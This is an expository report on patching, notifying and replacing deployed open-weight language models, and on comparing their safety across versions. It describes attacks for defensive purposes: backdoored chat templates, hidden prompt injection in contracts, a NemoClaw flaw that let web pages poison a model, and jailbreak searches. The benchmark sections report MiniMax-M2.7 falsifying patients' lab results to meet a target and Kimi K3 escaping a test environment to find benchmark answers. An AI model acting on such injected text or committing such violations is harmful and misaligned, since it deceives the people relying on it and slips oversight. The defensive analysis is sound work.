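| Hou and colleagues, April 2025 | 155,423 | Location, host and open functions |
| LeakIX, February 2026 | 12,269 | About 1,000 with a known flaw from 2024 |
| insecurestack, April 2026 | Over 25,000 | Location |
| Rapid7, November 2026 | 7,675 | 4,209 with signs of outside use |

Many of the other 92% of servers probably didn't exist when the flaw became public, and anyone who installed Ollama afterwards would have had a corrected version from the start. The 92% figure therefore doesn't show how many operators installed the fix. New installations can lower the share of vulnerable servers even if no operator upgrades. Measuring patching would require scanning the same servers before and after a notice to see which ones changed version.

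Version scans also depend on published notices. *Vulnerable Ollama instances*, a scan from July 2025, matched the version each server reported to known flaws listed on vulnerability websites. The same method would have missed the memory flaw that Ollama quietly fixed in February 2026, at least until the CVE record came out in May. The blog devtake pointed out that nobody knew how many exposed servers still ran a version without the fix.

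### What happens when someone contacts the operator

A scanner's flag or a CVE record has no effect until someone looks it up. Web security researchers have tested whether writing to the people affected helps, using a comparison group that got no message at first.

The most encouraging result came from Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read a server's memory. For *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Zakir Durumeric and colleagues contacted the operators of about 150,000 servers that were still vulnerable after weeks of news coverage. Patching was nearly 50% higher among the operators they notified. However, Heartbleed was exceptionally famous, and a fix was already available.

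In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Frank Li and colleagues sent notices about less well-known problems, including industrial control systems that anyone could reach over the internet. They varied whom they wrote to and how much they explained. The most effective notices were emailed to the contact listed in WHOIS, the public register of who holds an internet address, and gave the details in the message itself. Notices sent through national computer emergency teams were less effective. Even with the best approach, most recipients took no action, and many of those who did fixed only part of the problem. Reminders made no difference.

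In *Hey, You Have a Problem*, also from 2016, Ben Stock and colleagues found that security notices often lead to no fix because they don't reach the people responsible. They tried to report flaws in over 44,000 websites through channels such as general addresses at the site, WHOIS contacts and hosting companies. Of the 35,832 reports they sent, only 2,064 (5.8%) reached the people responsible. Owners who read the report fixed the flaw about 40% of the time. After a month, 74.5% of the sites were still vulnerable.

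About a quarter of the notified sites were no longer vulnerable, but many sites in the comparison group had also been fixed, and the emails made only a marginal difference. Without that group, the researchers could easily have credited the emails with updates that would have happened anyway. The same mistake is easy to make when downloads of a flagged model drop after a warning.

It would probably be even harder to find the right person to notify about a deployed model. More than 210,000 of the 320,102 AI services that Hou and colleagues found had no valid domain name, so there is no website with contact details. A researcher would often have to go through the hosting company. Amazon hosted 88,257 of the services, so its cooperation would help a good deal, but over 100,000 were with small hosts, universities and others. A server that isn't reachable from the internet, like the law firm's,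 can't be found this way.

Advice about the message itself should carry over better. An email to a deployer ought to name the file, explain how to recognise it and describe the fix, without making the reader visit a website. For the sentiment model, the fix would be to load the safetensors version from the same repository. For the second law firm's backdoored copy of gpt-oss-20b, the only advice may be to stop using it and find another, which is much more work for the reader. The web experiments mostly concerned problems with a known fix, so their results may overstate how well a notice of that kind would work.

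Nguyen and colleagues suggest a way around the missing addresses. Many frameworks use the same few Hugging Face functions to download models, so those functions could show a warning, or ask for approval, when someone requests a flagged model. Tools that check a project's dependencies for known flaws already give software developers similar warnings about ordinary packages. A warning at download would reach developers before they start using the model, but it would come too late for firms that already have a copy.

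Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of whether warning people who deploy open-weight models about a flagged model gets them to stop using it. Such a trial would be fairly easy to run on public code. Researchers could take the 817 repositories with non-test Python code that mentions a flagged model, exclude those where the flag looks wrong, and post a warning on a random half of the rest. A few months later, they could count how many repositories in each half had removed the model or switched to a safe file.

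## What can be fixed without replacing the model?

A deployer can sometimes act on a warning without replacing the model. Many flaws are in the software or files around the weights, and fixing them leaves the model's answers largely unchanged. Some behavioural flaws also have repairs that a deployer can load and later remove.

The table starts with the repairs furthest from the weights. The closer a repair is to the weights, the more of the earlier tests the deployer has to repeat.

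| Repair | Flaw it deals with | Who provides and applies it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close network access | Serving software that obeys strangers | Deployer | Machines that keep access can still attack |
| Update the serving software | Bugs in that software | Maintainers publish, deployer installs | Doesn't undo what an attacker already changed |
| Convert the model file | Code that runs on loading | Deployer, or whoever republishes the model | Leaves backdoors in the weights |
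| Restore the chat template | Formatting errors, planted instructions | Deployer | Needs a trusted copy |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Manipulation, harmful answers | Deployer | Misses some attacks, blocks some honest requests |
| Add a trained prefix or adapter | Behavioural flaws | Developer or a specialist makes it, deployer loads it | Can make the model refuse too much |
| Edit the weights | Behavioural flaws, backdoors | Developer or a specialist | Needs a full retest |

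### Closing the network and updating the software

For up to nine days in October 2026, operators could address the critical flaw in LMCache, the vLLM add-on, only by restricting access. LMCache can run as a separate server that several copies of vLLM share. This server unpacked incoming messages with pickle, so anyone who could reach it could run code on it. By default, it accepted connections only from its own machine. But The Hacker News reports that the project's own example for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, opened the server on every network interface, which exposed operators who copied the example.

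JFrog, the security company that found the flaw, advised operators to keep the server on the local machine or a trusted internal network. This solved the problem for operators who used one machine. Operators who shared the cache between machines could only reduce the risk this way, because any machine the firewall allows through can still run code on the server. They could also stop sharing the cache, since LMCache doesn't open the port when it runs inside a single vLLM process.

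According to OffSeq's copy of the advisory, dated October 16, the fixed version, 0.5.6, replaces pickle with a format that accepts only listed types of data. The official containers also no longer run with full administrator rights. Because the message format changed, operators probably have to update every machine that shares the cache at the same time. Some also needed a newer version of vLLM, because versions before 0.30.0 had a related bug that let one malformed request crash the server.

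Installing LMCache 0.5.6 fixes the flaw but does not show whether anyone has already exploited it. The flaw had been in LMCache since October 2025, and JFrog's advisory gave operators no way to check for past attacks. An operator whose server was reachable during that time might reasonably rebuild it and change any passwords stored there.

Some software updates only restrict access. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* describes a vLLM component that also unpacked network messages with pickle. The listed fix, in version 0.8.5, limits the connection to the private network address the operator has configured, so it protects the server only if that network is actually private. In a notice about similar flaws in SGLang, fixed in version 0.5.10, CERT/CC recommends that maintainers avoid pickle altogether.

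### Converting the file and restoring the template

Converting a pickle file to safetensors removes any attack code and keeps the weights, so the model should answer as before. The deployer should do this on an isolated machine, in case opening the old file runs the code.

Even when the weights are in a safe format, other parts of the download can be harmful. A GGUF file also contains the chat template, a small program that the serving software runs on every request. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) mentions an older flaw in llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp, that let a template run any code on the machine. Running templates in a restricted environment prevents that, but a template can still add hidden instructions to the conversation, because templates are designed to add text. Fogel and colleagues found that such templates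 worked on all 18 models they tested and that Hugging Face's scans missed them.

The deployer can fix this flaw by restoring a trusted template. The fix is unusually complete for a flaw in a model's behaviour because the weights never changed. The deployer needs a trusted copy to compare against, and a public list of trusted templates seems feasible because there are few to list. Fogel and colleagues found that about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files had only 3,130 different templates in April 2026.

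An attacker can also change the template after installation. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw, an AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks), in an isolated environment and can use Ollama to serve the model. In August 2026, *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) reported that NemoClaw made Ollama reachable from the network without a login. A malicious web page could use this access to add an instruction to the model's template. The instruction would then accompany every later conversation, even though the agent sends its own standing instructions, and the agent couldn't see it. Opening a new chat wouldn't remove the instruction, because the change is in the stored model rather than the conversation (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model*, 2026).

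For the same reason, updating NemoClaw fixes the vulnerability but doesn't by itself restore a model that someone has already altered. The public record gives administrators little reason to check for such changes. The CVE entry, reproduced in stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), mentions leaked information and denial of service but rates the effect on integrity as "none". That rating is hard to reconcile with a demonstration in which the researchers rewrote part of the model.

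It is unclear which version of NemoClaw fixes the flaw. NVIDIA listed 0.0.25 as both affected and fixed, so eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) advises checking for the specific code change instead. In The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), Luz said that 0.0.35 fixed the flaw on macOS and Linux, while Windows users had only a warning as of August 25. Version 0.0.30 would therefore count as fixed under NVIDIA's listing but not under Luz's account. It is safer to test directly whether Ollama accepts connections from other machines.

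To repair an altered model, the administrator can print the current template with Ollama and compare it with a known good copy. eSecurity Planet recommends keeping such copies for recovery. Checking the digest of the weights wouldn't reveal the change, since the weights haven't changed. If no trusted copy exists, the administrator can delete the model and download a pinned version again. If the agent had access to the company's code or accounts, someone should also check what it did while the planted instruction was there.

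### Filters

Restoring the template won't stop the law firm's model from obeying instructions hidden in a contract, because that weakness is in the weights. The firm can put filters around the model instead. An input filter could remove any text a human reader wouldn't see, then use a second model to check the rest for suspicious instructions. An output filter could hold back any reply that mentions another client.

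Filters miss some attacks and block some legitimate requests. Suppose the firm reviews 2,000 contracts a year and ten of them contain hidden instructions. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and stops 2% of honest contracts would catch nine of the ten attacks and stop about 40 honest contracts. A stricter setting might catch the tenth attack but would stop more honest contracts. Staff who see about four false alarms for every real attack may start approving everything. The catch rate could also fall over time, since an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until it gets through.

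An input filter checks the contract before the serving software applies the template, so it misses any instruction that the template adds. Fogel and colleagues tested altered templates on AI agents in two benchmarks, and the templates got past every prompt-injection defence the benchmarks offered. An output filter might still catch some of the results.

The template's position can also help the deployer. Fogel and colleagues suggest putting safety rules in the template, because users would find them harder to get around than ordinary standing instructions.

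Filters are easy to switch off, which is a serious problem for a developer trying to stop strangers from misusing its model. This matters much less to the law firm, which wants the filters for its own protection.

### Trained prefixes and adapters

A small trained component can change a model's behaviour without altering the original weights. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a short prefix that goes in front of every input. Training adjusts the prefix until the model's answers resemble those of a safer model, such as the developer's next major release. For Llama 2, the prefix adds 0.003% more parameters, or about 210,000 for a model with 7 billion.

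Arif and colleagues report that the prefixes reduced toxic language, bias and compliance with harmful requests about as much as switching to a safer model would, while keeping the text fluent. They propose that developers distribute prefixes between major releases, like software patches. A deployer could then get some of a newer model's safety improvements without switching models, provided someone makes a prefix for the exact model it uses.

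An adapter can do a similar job for derivatives. Companies often fine-tune a model, which can make it less careful about harmful requests, whether or not they notice. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, built an adapter to reverse this. In its simplest form, the method runs the original model on harmful and harmless prompts, records the numbers it computes internally, and averages them for each set. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with caution. Han and Takahashi turn that direction into a small weight change that a deployer can load and unload.

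The change needs no training and takes up little space. For each weight matrix (a large table of weights) it affects, the change is the product of one column and one row of numbers, so a matrix of 2,000 by 2,000 weights requires storing only 4,000 numbers instead of 4 million. One adapter can work for every model that descends from the same original, so its maker doesn't have to examine each derivative.

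Han and Takahashi tested the adapter on eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B and four related to Qwen3-1.7B, and compared each with the developer's own chat version. Their 15 benchmarks covered harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, needless refusals and general ability.

On average, the Llama models scored 4.9 points lower on safety than the original, and the adapter raised their scores by 8.5 points, making them safer than the original. Averaged across all four areas, the adapter recovered only 2.3 of the 4.2 points lost. Much of the remaining loss was in general ability, which the adapter did little to restore.

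Individual derivatives differed widely from the averages, with one 14.2 points less safe than the original and another 6.2 points safer. One of the eight models is the raw base model, which hadn't been through the chat version's training. Leaving it out reduces the average safety loss from 4.9 points to about 3.1.

The Qwen models' main problem was that they refused more harmless requests; they hadn't become less safe on average. The adapter still recovered about 36% of the overall loss, but versions that improved safety more tended to do worse on needless refusals or general ability. So a company that loads a safety adapter without first testing its model may worsen an existing problem, such as needless refusals, while trying to fix a safety problem the model doesn't have.

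Only 251 of the benchmarks' 12,538 prompts test prompt injection, which is the law firm's main concern. Han and Takahashi don't claim that the adapter withstands attackers who tailor their attacks to it or can inspect the weights, and they warn that such adapters could be misused if published. Much of the earlier research on these directions used them to remove a model's refusals.

### Editing the weights

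A developer or specialist can also repair a model's behaviour by editing its weights. One common method, described in *TRACE* (2026), starts by training an unsafe copy of the original model. Subtracting the copy's weights from the original's gives a patch, which should make a fine-tuned model safer when added to its weights. *TRACE* improves the patch by repeatedly simulating harmful fine-tuning and adjusting the patch to counter it. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can then apply the same patch to every model it fine-tuned from that original.

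Backdoors need a different repair, because a patch that makes a model more cautious won't necessarily stop it from skipping a clause when a trigger appears. Han and Takahashi mention two methods, Mudjacking and Patcher, that repair backdoors after deployment. The second law firm, whose quantised copy of gpt-oss-20b has a backdoor, probably doesn't need either, because it can download OpenAI's original and quantise it again. This does replace the weights, but the model is nearly the same, so the firm can keep its standing instructions and most of its other work.

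A behavioural repair may not survive later fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that even harmless training data can weaken them. If the firm applies a repair in March and trains the model on new contracts in June, it has to test the repair again. If the repair is a separate adapter, the firm can reload it after the training. But some research that Han and Takahashi cite found that the direction for refusals shifts during training, so the old adapter may fit the retrained model less well.

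### Carrying a developer's fix over to a derivative

Sometimes the developer corrects the weights itself and publishes a new version. This doesn't immediately help a company that runs a derivative, because installing the new version would discard the company's fine-tuning. Suppose Examplelab publishes a corrected `base-8b`, the invented model with a backdoor from which the insurance company made its claims assistant. The company may be able to carry the correction over with simple arithmetic:

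new derivative = old derivative + (new base − old base)

The company applies this to each weight separately. Say a weight was 0.50 in the old base. The company's fine-tuning raised it to 0.53, and Examplelab's correction lowered the base weight from 0.50 to 0.48. The new derivative gets 0.53 + (0.48 − 0.50) = 0.51, which includes both the company's change of +0.03 and Examplelab's change of −0.02.

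The sum requires no training, but it requires uncompressed copies of all three models, because quantisation can wipe out small differences. The company then compresses the result again for use. If it kept its fine-tuning as a separate adapter, it can load the adapter on the new base, which has the same effect as the sum. The adapter was trained on the old base, but it may still work if the new base is only slightly different.

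Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested the method on real releases. They write the sum as new base + (old derivative − old base), which gives the same result. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.0 chat model separately in three languages, then added each difference to the Llama 3.1 chat model. The scores are percentages on a multilingual test of general knowledge:

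| Language | Llama 3.0 after fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 as released | Llama 3.1 with the difference added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 43.2 | 27.7 | 43.2 |
| Malagasy | 30.8 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| Sinhala | 29.0 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

In Turkish, the new version was much worse than the old fine-tuned model, but adding the old fine-tuning to the new version recovered the whole loss without training. In Sinhala, the new version was already better than the old fine-tuned model, so adding the old fine-tuning didn't help.

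The result can also lag behind a model the developer trained on the new base. Lin and colleagues took the difference between Meta's raw Llama 3.0 and its chat version and added it to the raw Llama 3.1. The resulting model followed instructions slightly better than Meta's own Llama 3.1 chat model, but scored 29.9% on a set of hard maths problems, compared with 50.3% for Meta's.

The method works only if the old and new bases have the same architecture, with weight matrices of the same shapes, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. The two bases also have to be close. Lin and colleagues tested this with OLMo 2, whose developer published copies from different points in its training. They fine-tuned five of these copies on the same maths problems, then tried adding the difference fine-tuning made to one copy's weights to another copy. The last copy scored 65.5% on a maths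 test before any fine-tuning. Adding the difference from the copy just before it raised the score to 77.1%, slightly more than fine-tuning the last copy directly (75.5%). Adding the difference from the earliest copy lowered it to 19.6%.

All five copies had the same architecture, so matching shapes don't guarantee that the sum will work. Lin and colleagues conclude that the sum works best when the two versions are "linearly connected", which roughly means that any blend of their weights still performs well. The insurance company could roughly check this by averaging the weights of the old and new bases and testing the result. If the average produces nonsense, the sum probably will too.

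These experiments measured skills such as maths and languages, not whether a safety fix still works after the addition. The company's fine-tuning may have changed how the backdoor works, so Examplelab's correction might not remove all of it. The company would still have to try the advisory's trigger on the new derivative and repeat its own tests on claims letters.

Two separately trained models can be hard to combine even if they have the same architecture, because they may store similar features in different positions. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) presents a way to line up the two models and then transfer fine-tuning from one to the other without retraining. It leaves models with different numbers of layers to future research.

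If the replacement has a different architecture, the formula usually can't be calculated. If the old model has 32 layers and the replacement has 40, eight of the new layers have no counterpart in the old model. The remaining matrices may have different sizes, and the tokenizer may split text differently, so the same row of weights represents a different word fragment. The insurance company would then have to fine-tune the replacement from the start on its claims letters.

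## Is a newer version safer, and what does switching break?

Replacing a model is worth the work only if the new one is better in a way that matters to the deployer. Newer open-weight models tend to be safer, but a release is often no safer than the one before it, and a version that is safer overall can be worse in one respect.

### Successive versions of the same family

The safety of Google's Gemma models has improved unevenly across generations. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested one model from each of four generations with an automated search for jailbreaks. The search disguises 400 harmful requests, for example as role play or in Base64. In each of 200 rounds, it keeps the disguises that work best, then alters and recombines them. Another language model judges the responses, and an attack succeeds if the response is harmful and isn't a refusal.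 Mitra ran the search three times against each model and also tried the 400 requests undisguised.

| Model | Parameters | Attacks from the search that succeeded | Of those on cybercrime | Of those on misinformation | Undisguised requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | 21.3% | 70.4% | 7.4% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 19.0% | 47.2% | 16.7% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 33.7% | 83.3% | 79.6% | 11.3% |
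| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 12.3% | 1.9% | 52.8% | 4.6% |

A deployer that moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 probably got a model that was easier to manipulate. Every search against Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than any search against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, although three runs per model are too few for statistical significance. Gemma 4 was the safest overall but did much worse than Gemma 2 on misinformation, though its three runs varied widely. A news publisher and a bank could reasonably disagree about whether Gemma 2 or Gemma 4 is safer.

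The four models also differ in size, so the comparison mixes the effects of version and size. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found that larger open-weight models tended to commit fewer safety violations. Newer models also committed fewer violations overall, though the decline was less steady within the Qwen family.

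Newer models are usually more capable, but that alone doesn't make them safer. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as coding agents on tasks that contain traps, such as a software package that secretly sends passwords to an outside server during installation. The test checks that server's records to see whether the passwords arrived. Each task also has a harmless version, because a model can look safe by failing before it reaches the trap.

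Agents that did about equally well on the harmless twins differed markedly in how often they caused harm. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's own coding tool, completed 92.0% of the twins but caused harm in 20.9% of the tasks with traps that counted towards its safety score. A deployer therefore can't assume that a successor with better coding results is also safer.

A model can also do harm without being attacked, by breaking rules to meet a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests models in 40 such situations. In one, MiniMax-M2.7 had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial. It found only 30, so it changed the lab results of the other 25 patients in the database to make them qualify.

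Li and colleagues compared nine pairs of older and newer models. The newer model had a lower share of runs with a serious violation in five pairs and a higher share in four. Among the open-weight pairs, the share fell from 30.4% to 25.0% for GLM and from 42.5% to 35.9% for MiniMax, and it rose from 32.5% to 33.8% for Kimi and from 39.2% to 43.8% for a small Qwen model. With at most 80 runs per model, all four changes could be due to chance, though GLM's and MiniMax's violations became less severe. The clearest deteriorations were in closed models, such as GPT, which went from 6.3% in version 5.1 to 21.2% in version 5.5.

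Newer models generally write more secure code. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) had 32 models complete 119 programming tasks 100 times each, then ran the programs against ordinary tests and attacks. The models included three successive releases from each of seven families, five of them open-weight. In all five open-weight families, the share of programs that worked but were insecure was 4 to 9 percentage points lower in the newest release than in the first. The middle release brought no significant improvement in any of them.

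Some weaknesses got worse even as the totals improved. On tasks that involve loading untrusted data, nearly all the working programs from the newest DeepSeek models were insecure. The pickle flaw in LMCache was a mistake of this kind. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to rerun security checks after every model change, whatever the overall trend.

### How much depends on the test

A deployer can't reliably compare its current model's safety score from one report with a replacement's score from another, because the testing method can affect the score more than the choice of model. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tried to jailbreak eight open-weight models, including gpt-oss-20b, first with a single message and then over a conversation of several messages. The conversations succeeded two to ten times as often.

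The attack success rate for conversations ranged from 25.86% for Google's small Gemma-3-1B-IT to 92.78% for Mistral Large-2, more than three times as high. Mistral Large-2's rate for single messages was about 70 points lower, or roughly 23%. Comparing that single-message rate with Gemma's conversation rate would make the two models look about equally resistant.

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found a much smaller difference. Attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in single messages and 24.1% in conversations. That experiment put the same attacks into both formats, whereas Cisco used conversations designed to steer the model gradually, which probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. Even so, many attacks worked in only one format, so a test that used only single messages would have missed those that needed a conversation. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that attacks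 succeeded more often as the number of turns increased.

The success rates also depend on what counts as a success. Mitra originally counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success, which gave rates of 34% to 69% for the Gemma models. Counting only harmful responses lowered the rates to between 12% and 34%. Gemma 3 was worst and Gemma 4 best under both definitions, so the ranking seems more reliable than the percentages.

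A deployer that tests the replacement with its old attacks will probably overestimate the improvement. When Mitra replayed the attacks developed against Gemma 3 on Gemma 4, only 2.4% succeeded, but a new search against Gemma 4 reached a 12.3% success rate. The old attacks mostly exploited weaknesses particular to Gemma 3. They are still useful for checking that a known problem has gone, but they don't reveal weaknesses specific to the new model.

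### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the choice of baseline

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of its open-weight Kimi K3. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data and from the practice environments used for reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot said it didn't want to release open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability.

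*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's test of whether models can exploit real software flaws. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, the released Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%.

K3.1 Pro is safer than the unfiltered version because it fails 19% of the hacking tasks, compared with 9.5%. But it is also more than twice as good at hacking as K3, the model people were already running. The unfiltered version is the right baseline for judging whether Moonshot's filtering worked, but Moonshot never released it, so a deployer choosing between K3 and K3.1 Pro can ignore its 90.5% success rate.

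K3 was not harmless either. The British and American government testing centres, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), evaluated it jointly. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations. It scored 32% in that evaluation, close to Moonshot's 33.3%, but the tests were different, so the similarity means little.

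All these scores measure misuse risk, meaning the harm someone could do to others with the model. They are of very little use for judging the law firm's own risks, such as whether hidden text in a contract can manipulate its chatbot. The firm's choice also has almost no effect on misuse, because a criminal can download K3.1 Pro whether or not the firm does. For contract review, the share of false claims in Moonshot's stress test is more relevant. It fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro.

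The two risks overlap when a model works as an agent inside a company's network. An attacker who takes control of the agent with a planted instruction can also use its hacking skills. The agent may also use those skills without an attacker. Constantin mentions that K3 escaped from a test environment in August to find a benchmark's answers online. But a company that uses the model to look for security flaws in its own software would want those skills. Moonshot argues that open-weight models can help organisations secure older systems that get little attention.

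### Cases the old model got right

A replacement that is better on average can still fail on items that the old model got right. Each such failure is a negative flip, and the negative flip rate is the share of all test items that are negative flips.

Suppose the law firm tests both models on 1,000 questions about past contracts. The old model gets 900 right and the new one 920:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
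|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 850 | 50 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 30 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but the negative flip rate is 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%. The 50 new errors may do more harm than the 70 corrections do good, because lawyers who have used the chatbot for a year know roughly where it goes wrong and check those answers. They have no reason to check a type of clause it has always got right.

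The gain is also less certain than it looks. The models differ on 120 questions, and the new one does better on 70 of them. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in five real updates of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These are the results on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a broad test of knowledge and reasoning:

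| Update | Change in accuracy (points) | Negative flips | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 365 | 12.2% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 277 | 9.2% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 234 | 7.8% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 274 | 9.1% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | +14.2 | 217 | 7.2% |

(Sheng and Lu divide by the items the old model got right instead of by all items, so their published rates are higher. The firm's 5% would be 5.6% by their method.)

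These rates probably overstate what a deployer would see on work its model does well. The old models, answering without reasoning first, got only 28% to 42% of the questions right, so some of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses. The move from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 broke only 31 of 1,196 correct answers on school maths problems, which Qwen2.5 solved easily, but 40 of 296 on programming problems. The most extreme case was Mistral on harder maths, where the update raised accuracy by 1.8 points but broke 248 of 449 correct answers.

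On multiple-choice questions, the answers that break after a switch tend to be the ones the old model was least sure of, but this pattern weakens for maths and largely disappears for code. A deployer therefore can't limit its tests to questions the old model was unsure about.

Small upgrades deserve as much testing as big ones, and maybe more. *MUSCLE* (2024) examined updates within the Llama, Vicuna and Phi families and found more negative flips where performance improved less. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) studied text classifiers and found negative flips even after very slight changes to how a model was trained.

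### Ways to reduce negative flips

*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* found that combining the predictions of several models reduces negative flips, but the deployer then has to run them all. Blending the weights of the old and new models leaves only one model to run. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), this cut negative flips by up to three times and kept the gain in accuracy. Those experiments also used text classifiers, and blending requires the two models to have matching weights, as does carrying a correction over to a derivative.

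*MUSCLE* instead trains an adapter that makes the new model more consistent with the old one. This reduced negative flips while mostly preserving the gains, and it worked best when the two versions performed similarly. Before release, developers can use *FlipGuard* (2024) to limit the regressions that arise when they train a model on people's preferences between answers. The paper also describes an older technique in which the old model picks the best of several candidate answers from the new one.

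Sheng and Lu tried keeping both models and using a warning sign to send the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old one. The best warning sign differed between updates. For Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 on school maths, the new model's own confidence caught 40% of the negative flips. For the Gemma update on programming tasks, the new model's confidence caught none, while a measure of how differently the two models rated the old model's answer caught 29.4% and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. That was the only clear net gain in the three cases they tested, because sending requests back also loses answers that only the new model gets right. They chose the warning signs after seeing the results, which a deployer couldn't do.

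These methods are a poor fit for a deployer switching because of a security flaw. Sending requests back to a backdoored model keeps the backdoor in use. Blending its weights into the replacement, or training the replacement to agree with it, could carry the flaw over. The methods make more sense when the old model is just out of date.

### Prompts, fine-tuning and hardware

The law firm has probably added to its standing instructions to correct one model's habits. If gpt-oss-20b kept leaving out clause numbers, someone added a line asking for them. A different model may not need the line, or may follow it so literally that every answer becomes a list of clauses.

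Li and colleagues found that models can respond very differently to the same wording. They gave each model every task in two versions, one that stressed the importance of a target and one that ordered the model to meet it. With the order, the share of runs with a serious violation rose from 27.5% to 45.0% for gpt-oss-120b but fell from 27.5% to 22.5% for GLM-5.1. The fall is only two runs out of 40, but it gives no sign that GLM-5.1 shares gpt-oss-120b's weakness. A firm that switches models therefore needs to repeat the safety tests of its instructions on the new one.

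Switching models can also break the settings around them. Santos de Moura and colleagues adopted a test that limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, which was enough for older models. Newer models use tokens to reason before they answer, so the researchers had to raise the limit to 65,536 for most of the models they ran. A deployer that kept its old limit might get truncated answers, or none at all, and blame the model. Safeguards in a customised chat template, such as the prompt-injection checks one user wrote for gpt-oss, also don't carry over unless someone rewrites them for the new model's format.

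If the insurance company has to redo its fine-tuning, it also needs new safety tests, because even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards, as Casper and colleagues warned. The company might pick a replacement for its good safety scores, but those scores were measured on the developer's version, and the model may be less safe once the company trains it on claims letters.

The replacement may not fit on the deployer's machines, either. Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, and its successor, K3, has 2.8 trillion, according to the company's *Kimi K3*. K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each token, but the server normally has to hold all of them in memory. At 4 bits per parameter, K2.6's weights take up about 500 GB and K3's about 1,400 GB. A server with eight of NVIDIA's H200 processors has about 1,100 GB, so it can run K2.6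 but not K3.

A company with that server could use a more heavily compressed copy. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores most of K3 at 2.5 bits per parameter and fits on one such machine, but compression can weaken a model's protections. A smaller model is another option, but it may also be less secure. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared large and small models from the same release, and the small model left more insecure code in eight of the nine comparisons that showed a significant difference. The company also has to read the new licence, since successors don't always keep the old terms. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes K3's licence as restrictive.

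### A migration step by step

If the law firm decides to replace gpt-oss-20b, it starts by recording exactly what it runs now, including the commit and digest of the weights, the template, the serving software's version, the standing instructions and the adapter. Without this record, it can't fairly compare the new setup with the old one or switch back.

Next the firm builds a fixed test set, such as the 1,000 questions about past contracts, with answers that a lawyer has confirmed. The set should include ordinary work, rare clauses that would be expensive to miss, and contracts with hidden instructions, some of them written specifically to fool the new model. The firm sets aside a third of the questions and doesn't look at them while it adjusts the new model's instructions and retrains the adapter. Otherwise it could end up with instructions that work well only on the test.

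The firm then runs both models on the test set and compares their answers question by question. If the serving software adds randomness to the answers, each question needs several runs, or chance differences will look like regressions. A lawyer should read every answer that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. At ten minutes each, the 120 changed answers in the earlier example would take 20 hours, which helps explain why firms put migrations off. It's best to decide beforehand which errors would stop the migration. For example, a new model that misses an unlimited-liability clause the old one caught may be unacceptable no matter how many dates it gets right.

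After that, the firm runs both models on every new contract. Staff see only the old model's answers, and someone compares the two sets afterwards. This catches problems with documents that nobody thought to put in the test set, such as bad scans. It requires enough hardware for both models. If the models can send emails or change files, the firm has to disable those actions for the new one, or they will happen twice.

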